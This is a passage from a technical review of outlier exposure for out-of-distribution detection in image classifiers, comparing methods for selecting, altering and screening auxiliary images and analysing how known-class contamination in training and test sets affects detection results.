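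ASCOOD also rescales the network's features and uses a different detection score. Its average error rose to 40.8% with another common way of rescaling the features, so much of its advantage does not come from the outliers. The results for outlier exposure are also unusually poor, with an AUROC on iSUN of only 83.8% for CIFAR-10. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* also used Tiny ImageNet, but its classifier trained with outlier exposure accepted no iSUN images at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, which requires an AUROC of at least 95%.

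*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) creates artificial outliers by mixing the features of labelled images from different classes. On near outliers, its results are close to those of outlier exposure. With in-distribution images as the positive class, outlier exposure had a higher AUPR for CIFAR-10 (94.6% against 93.8%) and ImageNet-200 (70.5% against 68.2%), while BootOOD had a higher AUPR for CIFAR-100 (84.9% against 83.8%). Synthetic outliers are thus a reasonable option when no suitable real images are available, although *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls sampling diverse and representative outliers a key challenge.

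### Closeness to the classifier's classes

Lee and colleagues argued that training outliers should lie close to the classifier's own data, but later experiments only partly support this. In a preliminary test, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers for a handwritten-digit classifier, and its AUPR rose from 94.2% to 97.0%. Most of those photographs look nothing like digits, so distant images can help too.

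To test closeness more directly, they gave extra weight to the auxiliary images that the network found hardest. This improved detection of the hardest outliers but made the detector slightly worse on noise and other images without natural local detail. Emphasizing difficult examples teaches the network to make fine distinctions, but may leave it less able to detect images that are strange in simpler ways.

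Yao and colleagues saw a similar pattern with an ImageNet-200 classifier and auxiliary images from the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes. At a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, outlier exposure reduced the share of near outliers accepted from 70.4% to 59.1%. The share of far outliers accepted hardly changed, from 54.5% to 55.0%, though their AUROC rose from 88.8% to 90.5%.

Closeness can also keep the network from relying on superficial differences. In text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection improved significantly when they made the auxiliary text look more like the labelled text. Without this step, the network could tell the two apart using easy cues that didn't help it detect new outliers. The resizing traces that Bitterwolf and colleagues warn about cause the equivalent problem in images.

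*RODEO* (2025) recommends that generated outliers be diverse, realistic and close to the normal data. It edits normal images with a diffusion model, guided by text related to their labels. Using only the images or only the text worked less well.

Close outliers may be a poor choice when there are very few of them. When Liznerski and colleagues searched for the best and worst single outlier images, they found that the worst more often had colours similar to those of the normal class. A single close example may teach the network to reject features that normal images also have. With a large and varied set, other images can correct that mistake.

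## Can the most useful images be selected or extended?

The classifier soon learns little from much of a large auxiliary set, because the gradient of the outlier term shrinks as a prediction gets closer to uniform. With ten classes and a top probability of 12%, the gradient on the top logit is only 0.02, but processing the image takes as much computation as before. In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) observed that images became uninformative in this way for a CIFAR-10 classifier that had a reject class and trained on random draws from 80 Million Tiny Images. At epoch 30 of 100, most of the 400,000 auxiliary images they scored already had a reject probability close to 1, and the proportion grew as training continued.

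Researchers have responded by selecting images that still produce a useful gradient, or by altering images until they do. Except where noted, "error" below means the share of outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

### Learning a weight for every image

Li and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Background Data Resampling for Outlier-Aware Classification*, give each auxiliary image $x_i$ a weight $w_i$ and use a weighted outlier loss:

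$$L_{\text{out}}(\theta; w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, H(U; f(x_i))}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The algorithm starts from a trained classifier, with $w_i = 1$ for every image, and repeats two updates:

1. Change $\theta$ to reduce the classification loss plus $0.5\, L_{\text{out}}$.
2. Change the image weights $w$ to increase $L_{\text{out}}$, which gives more weight to images with confident predictions.

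It then keeps image $i$ with probability $\min(1, \gamma N w_i / \sum_j w_j)$, where $N$ is the size of the pool and $\gamma$ is the share to keep.

Li and Vasconcelos choose weights that increase the loss. They first considered weights that reduce it, but these favour images that already have uniform predictions, so the classifier hardly changes and the search stops early.

They tested the method with ImageNet-1K as the pool. The table gives FPR95 with outliers as the positive class, so it measures the share of in-distribution images that the detector wrongly flags as outliers.

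| Auxiliary images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 54.8% | 62.4% |
| Whole pool | 2.2% | 8.5% | 3.8% |
| Random 10% | 2.9% | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| Resampled 10% | 1.9% | 6.4% | 1.3% |

The resampled tenth did better than the whole pool on this measure, although the whole pool had a slightly higher AUROC and AUPR for CIFAR-10. Resampling's advantage over random selection was larger with fewer images. With 1% of the pool, the CIFAR-100 classifier had an AUPR of 80.5% with resampled images and 63.8% with random ones.

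Learning the weights requires training on the whole pool first, so the method saves computation only if someone reuses the selected images. Reuse seems to work. When Li and Vasconcelos used the 10% of images selected for CIFAR-100 for a Tiny ImageNet classifier, the AUPR was 97.5%, compared with 95.2% for random images and 98.8% for images selected for Tiny ImageNet.

### Choosing again in every epoch

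A fixed selection can't adapt as the classifier improves. Chen and colleagues therefore select new images before each epoch, using a network with a reject class. Their simpler method, NTOM (natural training with informative outlier mining), has the usual objective for a reject class, except that the second average covers only the selected images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[-\ln f_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{sel}}\left[-\ln f_{k+1}(x')\right]$$

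The weight $\lambda$ is 1. Each epoch has four steps:

1. Draw 400,000 images at random from the pool.
2. Compute the reject probability of each image and sort the images from lowest to highest.
3. Skip a share $q$ of the 400,000 from the start of the list, then keep the next 100,000.
4. Train for one epoch on the labelled images and the selected ones.

With $q = 0$, the network trains on the images that are hardest for it to recognise as outliers. ATOM adds adversarial training. It slightly alters half of the images in each batch to lower their reject probability, so that the detector also learns to resist deliberate manipulation.

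The best evidence that selection itself helps comes from comparing ATOM with the same adversarial training on random images. Selection reduced the error from 2.7% to 1.7% for CIFAR-10 and from 51.5% to 32.3% for CIFAR-100, in one run each. NTOM's errors were 1.9% and 36.9%.

Selection adds moderate computation, because scoring an image requires only a forward pass through the network. In *POEM*, Ming, Fan and Li (2022) measured 7.4 hours of training for NTOM, which selects its images, compared with 5.0 hours for the energy margin loss with random images.

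### Sampling possible boundaries

NTOM selects images using only the current network's scores. If those scores are wrong, it may repeatedly skip images that would correct them. Ming and colleagues address this with POEM (posterior sampling-based outlier mining), which tracks uncertainty about the boundary between in-distribution images and outliers.

POEM applies a linear model to the network's features $\phi(x)$. The model's output, $w^\top\phi(x)$, estimates the log-odds that $x$ is an outlier, and the boundary score is

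$$G(x) = -\left|w^\top \phi(x)\right|$$

The score is highest, at zero, when the two possibilities are equally likely. Suppose three auxiliary images have log-odds of 4, 0.2 and −4, which correspond to outlier probabilities of 98%, 55% and 2%. POEM ranks the image at 55% first. A rule that picks the lowest outlier probability, as NTOM does with $q = 0$, would pick the one at 2%.

The weights $w$ are uncertain, so POEM draws them from a probability distribution. Bayesian linear regression gives this distribution in closed form:

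$$w \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\sigma^{-2}A^{-1}\Phi t,\; A^{-1}\right), \qquad A = \sigma^{-2}\Phi\Phi^\top + \Sigma^{-1}$$

The columns of $\Phi$ are the features of recent training images, and $t$ holds their target log-odds, which are 3 for an auxiliary image and −3 for a labelled one (outlier probabilities of 95% and 5%). $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise in those targets, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of $w$ before the model has seen any data. Where there are few examples, the distribution stays wide and the estimated boundary varies more between draws. Drawing the boundary at random in this way is called Thompson sampling, and it leads POEM to select images that it would miss if it used a single best estimate.

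In each epoch, POEM does the following:

1. Draw one set of weights $w$.
2. Compute the boundary scores of 400,000 auxiliary images and keep the 50,000 with the highest scores.
3. Train the network for one epoch on these and the labelled images, using the energy margin loss of Liu and colleagues.
4. Store the new features and update the distribution of $w$.

Ming and colleagues trained on ImageNet-RC, which consists of random crops from small versions of the ImageNet-1K images. With the same loss, random selection gave an error of 4.6% for CIFAR-10 and 19.3% for CIFAR-100, and POEM reduced these to 2.5% and 15.1%. Using three times as many random images only lowered the CIFAR-100 error to 19.2%, and it lengthened training from 5.0 to 8.9 hours. POEM took 10.3 hours, or 7.9 if selection stopped before the end of training.

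Some of POEM's lead over NTOM comes from its loss function. When both methods used a reject class, POEM's error was 2.8% on CIFAR-10 and 17.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.4% and 20.0% for NTOM.

POEM's sensitivity to the size of the pool depends on the measure, though Ming and colleagues describe it as insensitive. For CIFAR-10, halving the pool lowered the AUROC only from 99.40% to 99.29% but raised the error from 2.5% to 4.2%, almost as high as the 4.6% for random selection from the full pool.

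### When hard images show the classifier's own classes

An auxiliary image may get a confident prediction of "cat" because it shows a cat, so selecting hard images can make contamination worse. Suppose 4,000 images in a sample of 400,000 show known classes. A random 100,000 would contain about 1,000 of them, but the hardest 100,000 could contain all 4,000.

The images favoured by Li and Vasconcelos's method show that the risk is real. For CIFAR-10, the five ImageNet classes that gained the most were sorrel (a type of horse), tabby cat, airliner, Egyptian cat and convertible. All five fall within CIFAR-10's own horse, cat, aeroplane and automobile classes, though Li and Vasconcelos interpret the result as a preference for images close to the labelled data. For CIFAR-100, the top five were tiger, jaguar and three kinds of spider, and CIFAR-100 has classes for tigers and spiders.

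These images could still harm a classifier that detects outliers well on average. The test outliers were noise, textures, scenes and house numbers, so a classifier could detect them well and still become less certain about cats.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect by varying $q$, the share of the hardest images to skip. These are ATOM's errors with 80 Million Tiny Images as the pool:

| Share skipped ($q$) | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
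|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 44.4% |
| 0.125 | 1.3% | 1.7% | 26.9% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 32.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.9% | 5.4% | 38.6% |

Training on the hardest images worked best for SVHN, whose house numbers have little in common with the pool. The CIFAR datasets are labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, and similar images remained in the pool even after Chen and colleagues removed the CIFAR ones. Skipping the hardest eighth of the sample reduced the error for CIFAR-100 by more than 17 percentage points.

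The best $q$ also depends on the pool. With ImageNet-RC, where Chen and colleagues expected far fewer near-duplicates, $q = 0$ worked best for all three classifiers. Ming and colleagues found the same for NTOM, where skipping an eighth of the images from that pool raised the error from 4.4% to 7.2% for CIFAR-10 and from 20.0% to 23.1% for CIFAR-100.

Chen and colleagues also analysed a simplified problem in which the auxiliary set mixes useful outliers, very distant ones and in-distribution examples. Training on the whole mixture can fail to distinguish good detectors from bad ones. They therefore estimate the centre of the in-distribution data and keep only the auxiliary examples whose distance from it lies between two limits. The lower limit removes most in-distribution examples, and the upper limit removes most of the very distant outliers. Selecting images by POEM's boundary score also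 leaves out those that look clearly in-distribution, but it can still include an in-distribution image that falls near the boundary, such as an unusual cat.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take almost the opposite approach for pools known to contain the classifier's own classes. They label auxiliary images that have very low energy with the predicted class and add them to the labelled examples, and they treat images with high energy as outliers. They discard the images in between because a wrong assignment would add noise to training. POEM selects these same uncertain images, so whether they are valuable or harmful depends on how clean the pool is.

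### Altering images with DivOE

Selection cannot help if the pool has no suitable images. DivOE, the method in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, alters some of the auxiliary images in each batch so that they produce a larger loss. For a batch of $n$ auxiliary images, of which a share $r$ are altered, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[-\ln f_y(x)\right] + \lambda\left[\frac{1}{n-rn}\sum_{\text{original}} H(U; f(x')) + \frac{1}{rn}\sum_{\text{altered}} \max_{\delta} H(U; f(x'+\delta))\right]$$

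The change $\delta$ can alter each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$. DivOE approximates the maximum in several steps, a technique borrowed from adversarial training:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + a\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x H(U; f(x^{(t)}))\right)\right)$$

Each step moves every pixel value by a fixed amount $a$ in the direction that increases the loss. The function $\Pi$ then limits each pixel's total change to at most $\epsilon$.

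Suppose the network already gives a photograph of a chair nearly equal probabilities for all classes. Small pixel changes might raise "cat" to 60%, and the picture would again produce a useful gradient. The paper calls this extrapolation, but the changes move images toward the classifier's boundary with the known classes, not farther away from it. Because the picture still shows a chair, this is less likely to contaminate the outlier pool than searching for new images that look like cats.

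DivOE could make detection worse when it altered every auxiliary image, and its benefit could disappear when $\epsilon$ was large. The amount of computation grows with the number of steps, because each step needs a forward and a backward pass for the altered images.

With Tiny ImageNet as the pool, DivOE reduced the error of plain outlier exposure from 13.8% to 11.7% for CIFAR-10 and from 27.7% to 24.8% for CIFAR-100. It also improved the selection methods. Adding it to POEM lowered the error from 17.8% to 15.2% for CIFAR-10 and from 26.5% to 25.1% for CIFAR-100.

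### Training against a range of distributions

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply a similar idea to the auxiliary set as a whole. Their method, DAL (distributional-augmented OOD learning), has the objective

$$\min_\theta \left[L_{\text{in}}(\theta) + \lambda \max_{W(D', D_{\text{aux}}) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D'}\left[H(U; f(x'))\right]\right]$$

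Here $L_{\text{in}}$ is the classification loss, $D_{\text{aux}}$ is the distribution of auxiliary images and $D'$ is any alternative distribution. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that images from one distribution must move to turn it into the other. All distributions within distance $\rho$ of $D_{\text{aux}}$ form a Wasserstein ball, and DAL trains on the worst one in it.

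DivOE limits the change to each image, while the Wasserstein ball limits the average change across images. If $\rho$ is 1 and there are two images, one could move a distance of 2 while the other stays in place. The search can therefore concentrate on the images where movement increases the loss most.

Nobody can search every distribution directly, but an equivalent form of the inner maximum treats the $m$ auxiliary images separately:

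$$\min_{\gamma \ge 0}\left[\gamma\rho + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \max_{x'}\left(H(U; f(x')) - \gamma\, c(x', x_i)\right)\right]$$

The function $c$ measures the distance moved, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty on that distance. In practice, DAL shifts the images' features instead of their pixels, which keeps the extra computation moderate. For each batch, it takes several gradient steps that increase the loss minus the penalty. It raises $\gamma$ if the average shift is larger than $\rho$ and lowers it if smaller, then trains the network on the shifted features.

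The motivation for DAL is an upper limit on the expected loss of ordinary outlier exposure at test time. Apart from terms that shrink as the number of training images grows, the limit is

$$\min_\theta\left[L_{\text{in}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}(\theta)\right] + \lambda K\, W(D_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{aux}})$$

where $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the expected outlier loss on auxiliary images, $D_{\text{test}}$ is the distribution of test outliers and $K$ limits how quickly the outlier loss can change with distance. The guarantee gets weaker as the test outliers move further from the auxiliary set. If they are at a distance of 5 and $\rho$ is 2, some distribution in the ball is at most 3 away from them.

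A larger ball is not always better, since searching more distributions can only increase the worst-case training loss. If $\rho$ is large enough for the ball to reach the labelled images, training also pushes the network towards uniform predictions on the images it has to classify.

On the CIFAR benchmarks, DAL reduced the average error by between 2.0 and 13.5 percentage points compared with plain outlier exposure.

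### Does the ranking survive a change of pool?

Ming and colleagues compared selection methods on CIFAR-10 with two pools, and the DivOE paper later compared them with a third. The table shows the average errors:

| Method | ImageNet-RC | 80 Million Tiny Images | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, random images | 9.7% | 4.3% | 13.8% |
| Energy margin loss, random images | 4.6% | 3.4% | 18.2% |
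| NTOM | 4.4% | 3.3% | 17.8% |
| POEM | 2.5% | 1.6% | 17.8% |
| DivOE | – | – | 11.7% |

The order was the same for the two large pools, but with Tiny ImageNet, plain outlier exposure did better than both selection methods. POEM's advantage over training on random images with the same energy loss shrank to only 0.3 percentage points. For CIFAR-100 it was 1.4 points, compared with 4.1 in Ming and colleagues' own test. MixOE, which blends labelled and auxiliary images, did about as well as outlier exposure for CIFAR-10 but much worse for CIFAR-100.

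The smaller pool may be only part of the reason. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images, which gives POEM much less to choose from than the 400,000 it normally scores in each epoch. But the DivOE paper also fine-tuned classifiers that were already trained, while Ming and colleagues trained theirs for 100 epochs, and the test sets differed slightly. The results show that the ranking isn't stable, but they don't isolate the cause.

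Changing the pool can affect the error more than selecting images from it. When Chen and colleagues replaced 80 Million Tiny Images with ImageNet-RC, the error of plain outlier exposure for CIFAR-100 fell from 49.2% to 18.5%. ATOM's error fell from 32.3% to 15.5%, so its lead shrank from 17 percentage points to three. For CIFAR-10, the same change raised the error from 3.7% to 9.7% for outlier exposure and from 1.7% to 4.1% for ATOM.

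The DivOE paper also reports results for DOE, a method that perturbs the network itself instead of selecting or altering images. With Tiny ImageNet as the pool, DOE's error for CIFAR-10 was 7.4%, compared with 11.7% for DivOE. For CIFAR-100, DOE's error was 30.7%, worse than the 27.7% of plain outlier exposure, but adding DivOE reduced DOE's error to 20.3%. The CIFAR-100 classifier was also less accurate with DOE (71.4%) than with outlier exposure (75.4%).

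The CIFAR tests of NTOM, POEM and DivOE used scenes, textures and, in some cases, house numbers as outliers. None of the averages includes the other CIFAR dataset, so they provide little evidence about near outliers. A tighter boundary should help most with these outliers, just as the 2018 weighting of hard examples helped with the hardest outliers.

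## How are auxiliary images screened, and what do leftover images of known classes do?

Many results on outlier exposure depend on 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman published in 2008 and withdrew in 2020. They took about 75,000 nouns from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning, and entered each noun into several image search engines. They shrank the results to 32 × 32 pixels and labelled each of the 79.3 million images with the noun used to find it. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are subsets of this collection, relabelled because the search labels were unreliable.

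Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, found ethnic slurs among the categories of 80 Million Tiny Images, with pictures of people filed under them. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that one racial slur had nearly 2,000 images and that the dataset included photographs taken up women's skirts without consent. In an apology reprinted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020), the creators blamed the automatic collection of images from WordNet nouns, and said that the images were too many and too small for manual inspection to guarantee a clean set. They took the dataset offline permanently and asked other researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

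Outlier exposure ignores the labels of auxiliary images, so the loss uses the pictures but not the slurs. The creators' point about inspection also applies to contamination, since nobody can search 79 million thumbnails for leftover images of known classes such as cats. Switching to ImageNet avoids only some of the ethical problems. Prabhu and Birhane found non-consensual and pornographic pictures there too, and they list no images in ImageNet, Places or OpenImages as collected with consent.

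Hendrycks and colleagues offer a smaller replacement, 300K Random Images, which is the cleaned set mentioned earlier. They removed images belonging to CIFAR, Places or LSUN classes, and images with "divisive metadata". The replacement is still a subset of the withdrawn collection, and their code page still links to a full copy of that collection.

The replacement is still used. In *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.tinyimages*, the PyTorch-OOD library includes it and describes it as "often used", and experiments from 2024 and 2025 trained on it. Other recent comparisons use Tiny ImageNet or TIN-597 instead, so it is no longer the only common choice.

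### Copies, near-duplicates and whole classes

Screening can remove three kinds of image:

- Exact copies: the same image files that appear in the labelled data or the test sets.
- Near-duplicates: the same photograph with a different crop or compression, or another photograph from the same series.
- Whole classes: every image that shows a known class, even if it looks nothing like any labelled photograph.

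The 2018 experiments removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images. PyTorch-OOD includes code adapted from that work. The code reads a list of the CIFAR images' positions in the collection and draws another image whenever it reaches one. The 2018 paper does not describe similar screening against Places365, LSUN or Textures.

Removing images by a list of their positions misses near-duplicates. The collection's creators had removed duplicates only among the results for a single noun, so the same photograph could appear under both "cat" and "tabby". Removing exact copies also leaves many other images of cats. The 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 make up less than 0.1% of the collection, so removing them hardly changes how common each class is. This fits Chen and colleagues' result with ATOM, where skipping the hardest images greatly reduced the error for CIFAR-100 even though the exact copies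 were already gone.

TIN-597 is an example of screening by class. Zhang and colleagues built it in three steps:

1. Start with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K.
2. Remove the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, which leaves 800.
3. Use WordNet to find and remove 203 classes related to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which leaves 597.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the third step removes images of the ten known classes and any overlap with CIFAR-100, which supplies test outliers. But it discards a quarter of the 800 classes, including some that resemble the known classes without belonging to them.

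WordNet is an imperfect guide to what a photograph shows. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, give the example of the "police dog" class in the larger ImageNet-21K. WordNet does not place it above or below any other dog class, but most pictures in the class show German shepherds. Checking class names also won't find a dog in the background of a picture labelled "sofa".

### What should contamination do?

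The ideal solution gives a prediction for how much leftover images of known classes should matter. Suppose a class makes up a share $s$ of the labelled images, and a share $c$ of the auxiliary images shows that same class. If the two groups look alike and no true outliers resemble them, the ratio of the two densities is $c/s$. The top probability for an unambiguous image of the class is then

$$\frac{1 + \lambda c/(sk)}{1 + \lambda c/s}$$

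With $\lambda = 0.5$ and equally common classes, this gives:

| Contamination of the auxiliary set | Confidence with 10 classes | Confidence with 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, spread evenly over all known classes | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1%, all from one known class | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 10%, all from one known class | 0.70 | 0.18 |

In the last two rows, confidence falls for the affected class and stays at 1.00 for the others. A classifier with many classes is more vulnerable to contamination from one of them, because each class makes up a smaller part of its labelled data.

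Metrics averaged over all classes can hide this damage. If a ten-class classifier has a confidence of 0.70 on every dog and 1.00 on every other in-distribution image, a threshold of 0.75 rejects every dog but only 10% of in-distribution images overall.

Evenly spread contamination should be much less harmful. It lowers confidence equally across the known classes, so their images still rank above clear outliers. Even if 90% of the auxiliary set mirrored the labelled data, a ten-class classifier would have a confidence of 0.72 on images of known classes and 0.10 on clear outliers.

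### What does contamination do in practice?

Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, tested evenly spread contamination directly. They kept 25,000 CIFAR training images as labelled data and mixed the other 25,000 into batches from 300K Random Images. They fine-tuned a Wide ResNet for 50 epochs and scored images by their energy. The table shows the average FPR95 over six sets of test outliers, and TaylorOE is their modified loss. Fukuda and Aizawa do not say which class is positive, so the figures are best compared only with each other.

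| Share of CIFAR images in the auxiliary data | CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | CIFAR-10, TaylorOE | CIFAR-100, outlier exposure | CIFAR-100, TaylorOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 50.1% | 41.5% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 4.5% | 50.5% | 42.1% |
| 25% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 52.5% | 42.7% |
| 50% | 6.6% | 5.2% | 57.8% | 42.8% |
| 90% | 16.8% | 8.7% | 78.0% | 50.9% |
| 95% | 28.1% | 11.4% | 82.3% | 61.3% |

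At 10% contamination, the error of plain outlier exposure rises by less than half a percentage point, which agrees well with the ideal solution. At 90% contamination, the error is about four times as high for CIFAR-10, and for CIFAR-100 it exceeds the 74.7% error of a classifier never fine-tuned with auxiliary images.

The ideal solution does not predict this collapse, but it describes only the class probabilities, not the energy. A shortage of outliers may be part of the cause. In a batch of 128 auxiliary images with 90% contamination, only about 13 are true outliers, so they have a tenth of their usual weight in the loss. A real network also has to give opposite predictions for images of the same kind, which can damage the features it uses for both tasks.

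The experiment tested only the milder kind of contamination, because the extra images came from all the known classes. If the same 10% came from a single class, the classifier could still do much worse on that class. The experiment also measured only detection.

### A loss that ignores confident predictions

TaylorOE reduces the influence of auxiliary images that probably show known classes. Fukuda and Aizawa replace the usual $-\ln p$, which has no upper limit, with the first $t$ terms of its Taylor series around $p = 1$:

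$$-\ln p \approx \sum_{n=1}^{t} \frac{(1-p)^n}{n}$$

The paper prints $n!$ in the denominator, but the correct series has $n$. With $t = 30$, the sum never exceeds about 4, however small $p$ becomes. The gradient on logit $l_j$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{k}\left(p_j \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i - w_j\right), \qquad w_i = 1 - (1-p_i)^t$$

If every $w_i$ were 1, this would be the usual $p_j - 1/k$. A class with a tiny probability has a weight close to zero, so it has little effect on the prediction.

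Suppose a ten-class network gives a leftover dog photograph 99.9% for "dog" and divides the rest equally. The gradient on the "dog" logit is 0.90 under plain outlier exposure but only 0.003 under TaylorOE with $t = 30$, so the photograph has almost no effect on training under TaylorOE. If the network instead gives a photograph of a fox 60% for "dog", the gradient is 0.50 under plain outlier exposure and 0.36 under TaylorOE, so the network still learns from the photograph under either method.

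This works only if images that get very confident predictions usually belong to known classes. An outlier that the network very confidently assigns to a known class is ignored too, although it would be among the most useful training images. This conflict appeared when Fukuda and Aizawa combined TaylorOE with DivOE, which alters images to make them harder. With half of the auxiliary set contaminated, adding DivOE raised TaylorOE's FPR95 for CIFAR-100 from 45.5% to 47.6%. The best $t$ also varied with the amount of contamination and the number of classes.

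Some of TaylorOE's benefit does not depend on contamination. On CIFAR-100, it beats plain outlier exposure by almost nine percentage points even with a clean auxiliary set. Its lead grows to 15 points at 50% contamination and 27 at 90%, and this growth is better evidence than the lead itself that TaylorOE handles leftover images well.

### Sorting a mixed pool during training

Another approach finds the leftover images and uses them as extra labelled data. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed UDG (unsupervised dual grouping) for this purpose. In each epoch, it does the following:

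1. Compute the features of all labelled and auxiliary images and sort them into groups with similar features, using 1,000 groups for CIFAR-10.
2. Work out what share of each group consists of labelled images from a single class.
3. If that share is above 80%, give the group's auxiliary images the same label and train on them as members of that class.
4. Train toward a uniform prediction on the remaining auxiliary images.

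For example, a group with 45 labelled cats and five auxiliary images is 90% labelled cats, so UDG labels the five as cats. A group with 30 labelled cats and 20 auxiliary images is only 60% labelled cats, so UDG still treats all 20 as outliers, even if they show cats. The next epoch starts again from the original labels, which gives UDG a chance to correct mistakes. UDG also trains the network to predict each image's group.

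The auxiliary set was Tiny ImageNet, whose 200 classes include at least six breeds of dog and three kinds of cat. If the classes are equally large, these dogs make up 3% of the set and these cats 1.5%. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, minimizing the training loss exactly would lower confidence to 0.88 on dogs and 0.94 on cats, without changing any classification.

With plain outlier exposure, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.9% to 91.9%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the leftover images. The earlier results support their explanation, since the same type of network lost only about 0.4 percentage points with TIN-597. But a Wide ResNet fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet lost only 0.3 points, so leftover images may do more harm when the network trains on them from the start.

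Peng and colleagues' method, predictive sample assignment (PSA), sorts images by energy and discards the uncertain ones. It first trains on labelled data for 30 epochs, then uses the energies of the labelled images to set its thresholds. For CIFAR-10, an auxiliary image joins the labelled data only if its energy is lower than that of 90% of the labelled images. It counts as an outlier if its energy is higher than that of 70% of them. At the end, PSA trains a network again on the final selection.

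These are the CIFAR-10 results. The error is the average share of outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

| Training | Source | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | Yang and colleagues | 58.3% | 94.9% |
| Outlier exposure on the whole pool | Yang and colleagues | 50.5% | 91.9% |
| Outlier exposure with UDG's filter | Yang and colleagues | 40.9% | 92.3% |
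| Full UDG | Yang and colleagues | 36.2% | 92.9% |
| Labelled images only | Peng and colleagues | 46.0% | 94.2% |
| PSA | Peng and colleagues | 13.1% | 94.5% |

Filtering clearly helps detection, but UDG recovers only about a third of the lost accuracy. PSA has a much lower error and no loss of accuracy. But Peng and colleagues took the results for outlier exposure and UDG from the earlier paper, and their own ordinary classifier was 12 percentage points better than the earlier one. The gap between 50.5% and 13.1% is therefore larger than the improvement from sorting the images.

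Their internal comparisons are more reliable. When PSA had to assign every image to one side or the other, its error rose to 20.5%, so discarding uncertain images lowers the error by about seven percentage points. Without the final training run, PSA's error was 19.0%. A similar extra run raised UDG's error on CIFAR-10 from 36.2% to 44.4%, probably because the network learned UDG's mistaken labels more thoroughly.

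PSA needs sensible thresholds. With a looser rule for accepting known classes and a very strict one for outliers, its error reached 87.4%, far worse than with no auxiliary images. CIFAR-100 is also much harder, with errors of 80.1% for outlier exposure, 75.5% for UDG and 60.4% for PSA.

### Known classes among the test outliers

Test sets can also contain images that are counted as outliers but show a known class, such as a dog. A detector that correctly recognises the dog then gets a worse score.

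Yang and colleagues checked the usual test sets for CIFAR in two steps. They picked out entire classes that match a known class, then looked for known objects in pictures from the other classes. They found these numbers of images with known classes:

| Test set | Images | CIFAR-10 classes | CIFAR-100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 | 2,502 |
| LSUN | 10,000 | 2 | 2,429 |
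| Places365 | 36,500 | 1,305 | 2,727 |

Their introduction puts the Tiny ImageNet share for CIFAR-10 at around 15%, but the count was 12%. They found no such images in Textures or SVHN. The high number for CIFAR-100 in LSUN probably comes from indoor scenes, since beds and couches are CIFAR-100 classes.

In one set of revised tests, images of known classes count as in-distribution. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues instead remove 1,203 such images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365.

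After the revision, detectors that had seemed almost perfect did much worse. With Tiny ImageNet as the outliers for CIFAR-10, the share accepted at the 95% threshold rose from 0.5% to 55.0% for ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, and from 1.6% to 50.6% for the energy score.

This is probably because the detectors were recognising the source of an image more than its content. The revised test has 11,207 in-distribution images, and the detector may reject only 5% of them, or about 560. A detector that could tell CIFAR from Tiny ImageNet perfectly, but not a Tiny ImageNet cat from a Tiny ImageNet chair, would have to accept about 647 of the 1,207 reassigned images, or 54%. It would then accept about 54% of the outliers as well, which is close to the measured values.

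The two kinds of contamination can also hide each other. A classifier that trains on unfiltered Tiny ImageNet learns to be unsure about the tabby cats in that dataset. If the test also counts tabby cats from Tiny ImageNet as outliers, this mistake improves the classifier's score.

### The ImageNet audit

The problem is worse for ImageNet-1K, whose thousand classes cover much of what people photograph. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets, ignoring unclear cases. They counted an image as contaminated if it showed a known class, even in the background.

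Images of known classes can end up in a test set in two ways. Categorical contamination comes from the choice of classes, as when a test set includes "hayfield" although "hay" is a known class. Incidental contamination comes from individual pictures, such as a table knife next to a plate, or a "striped" texture picture that shows a zebra. Checking class names can prevent only categorical contamination.

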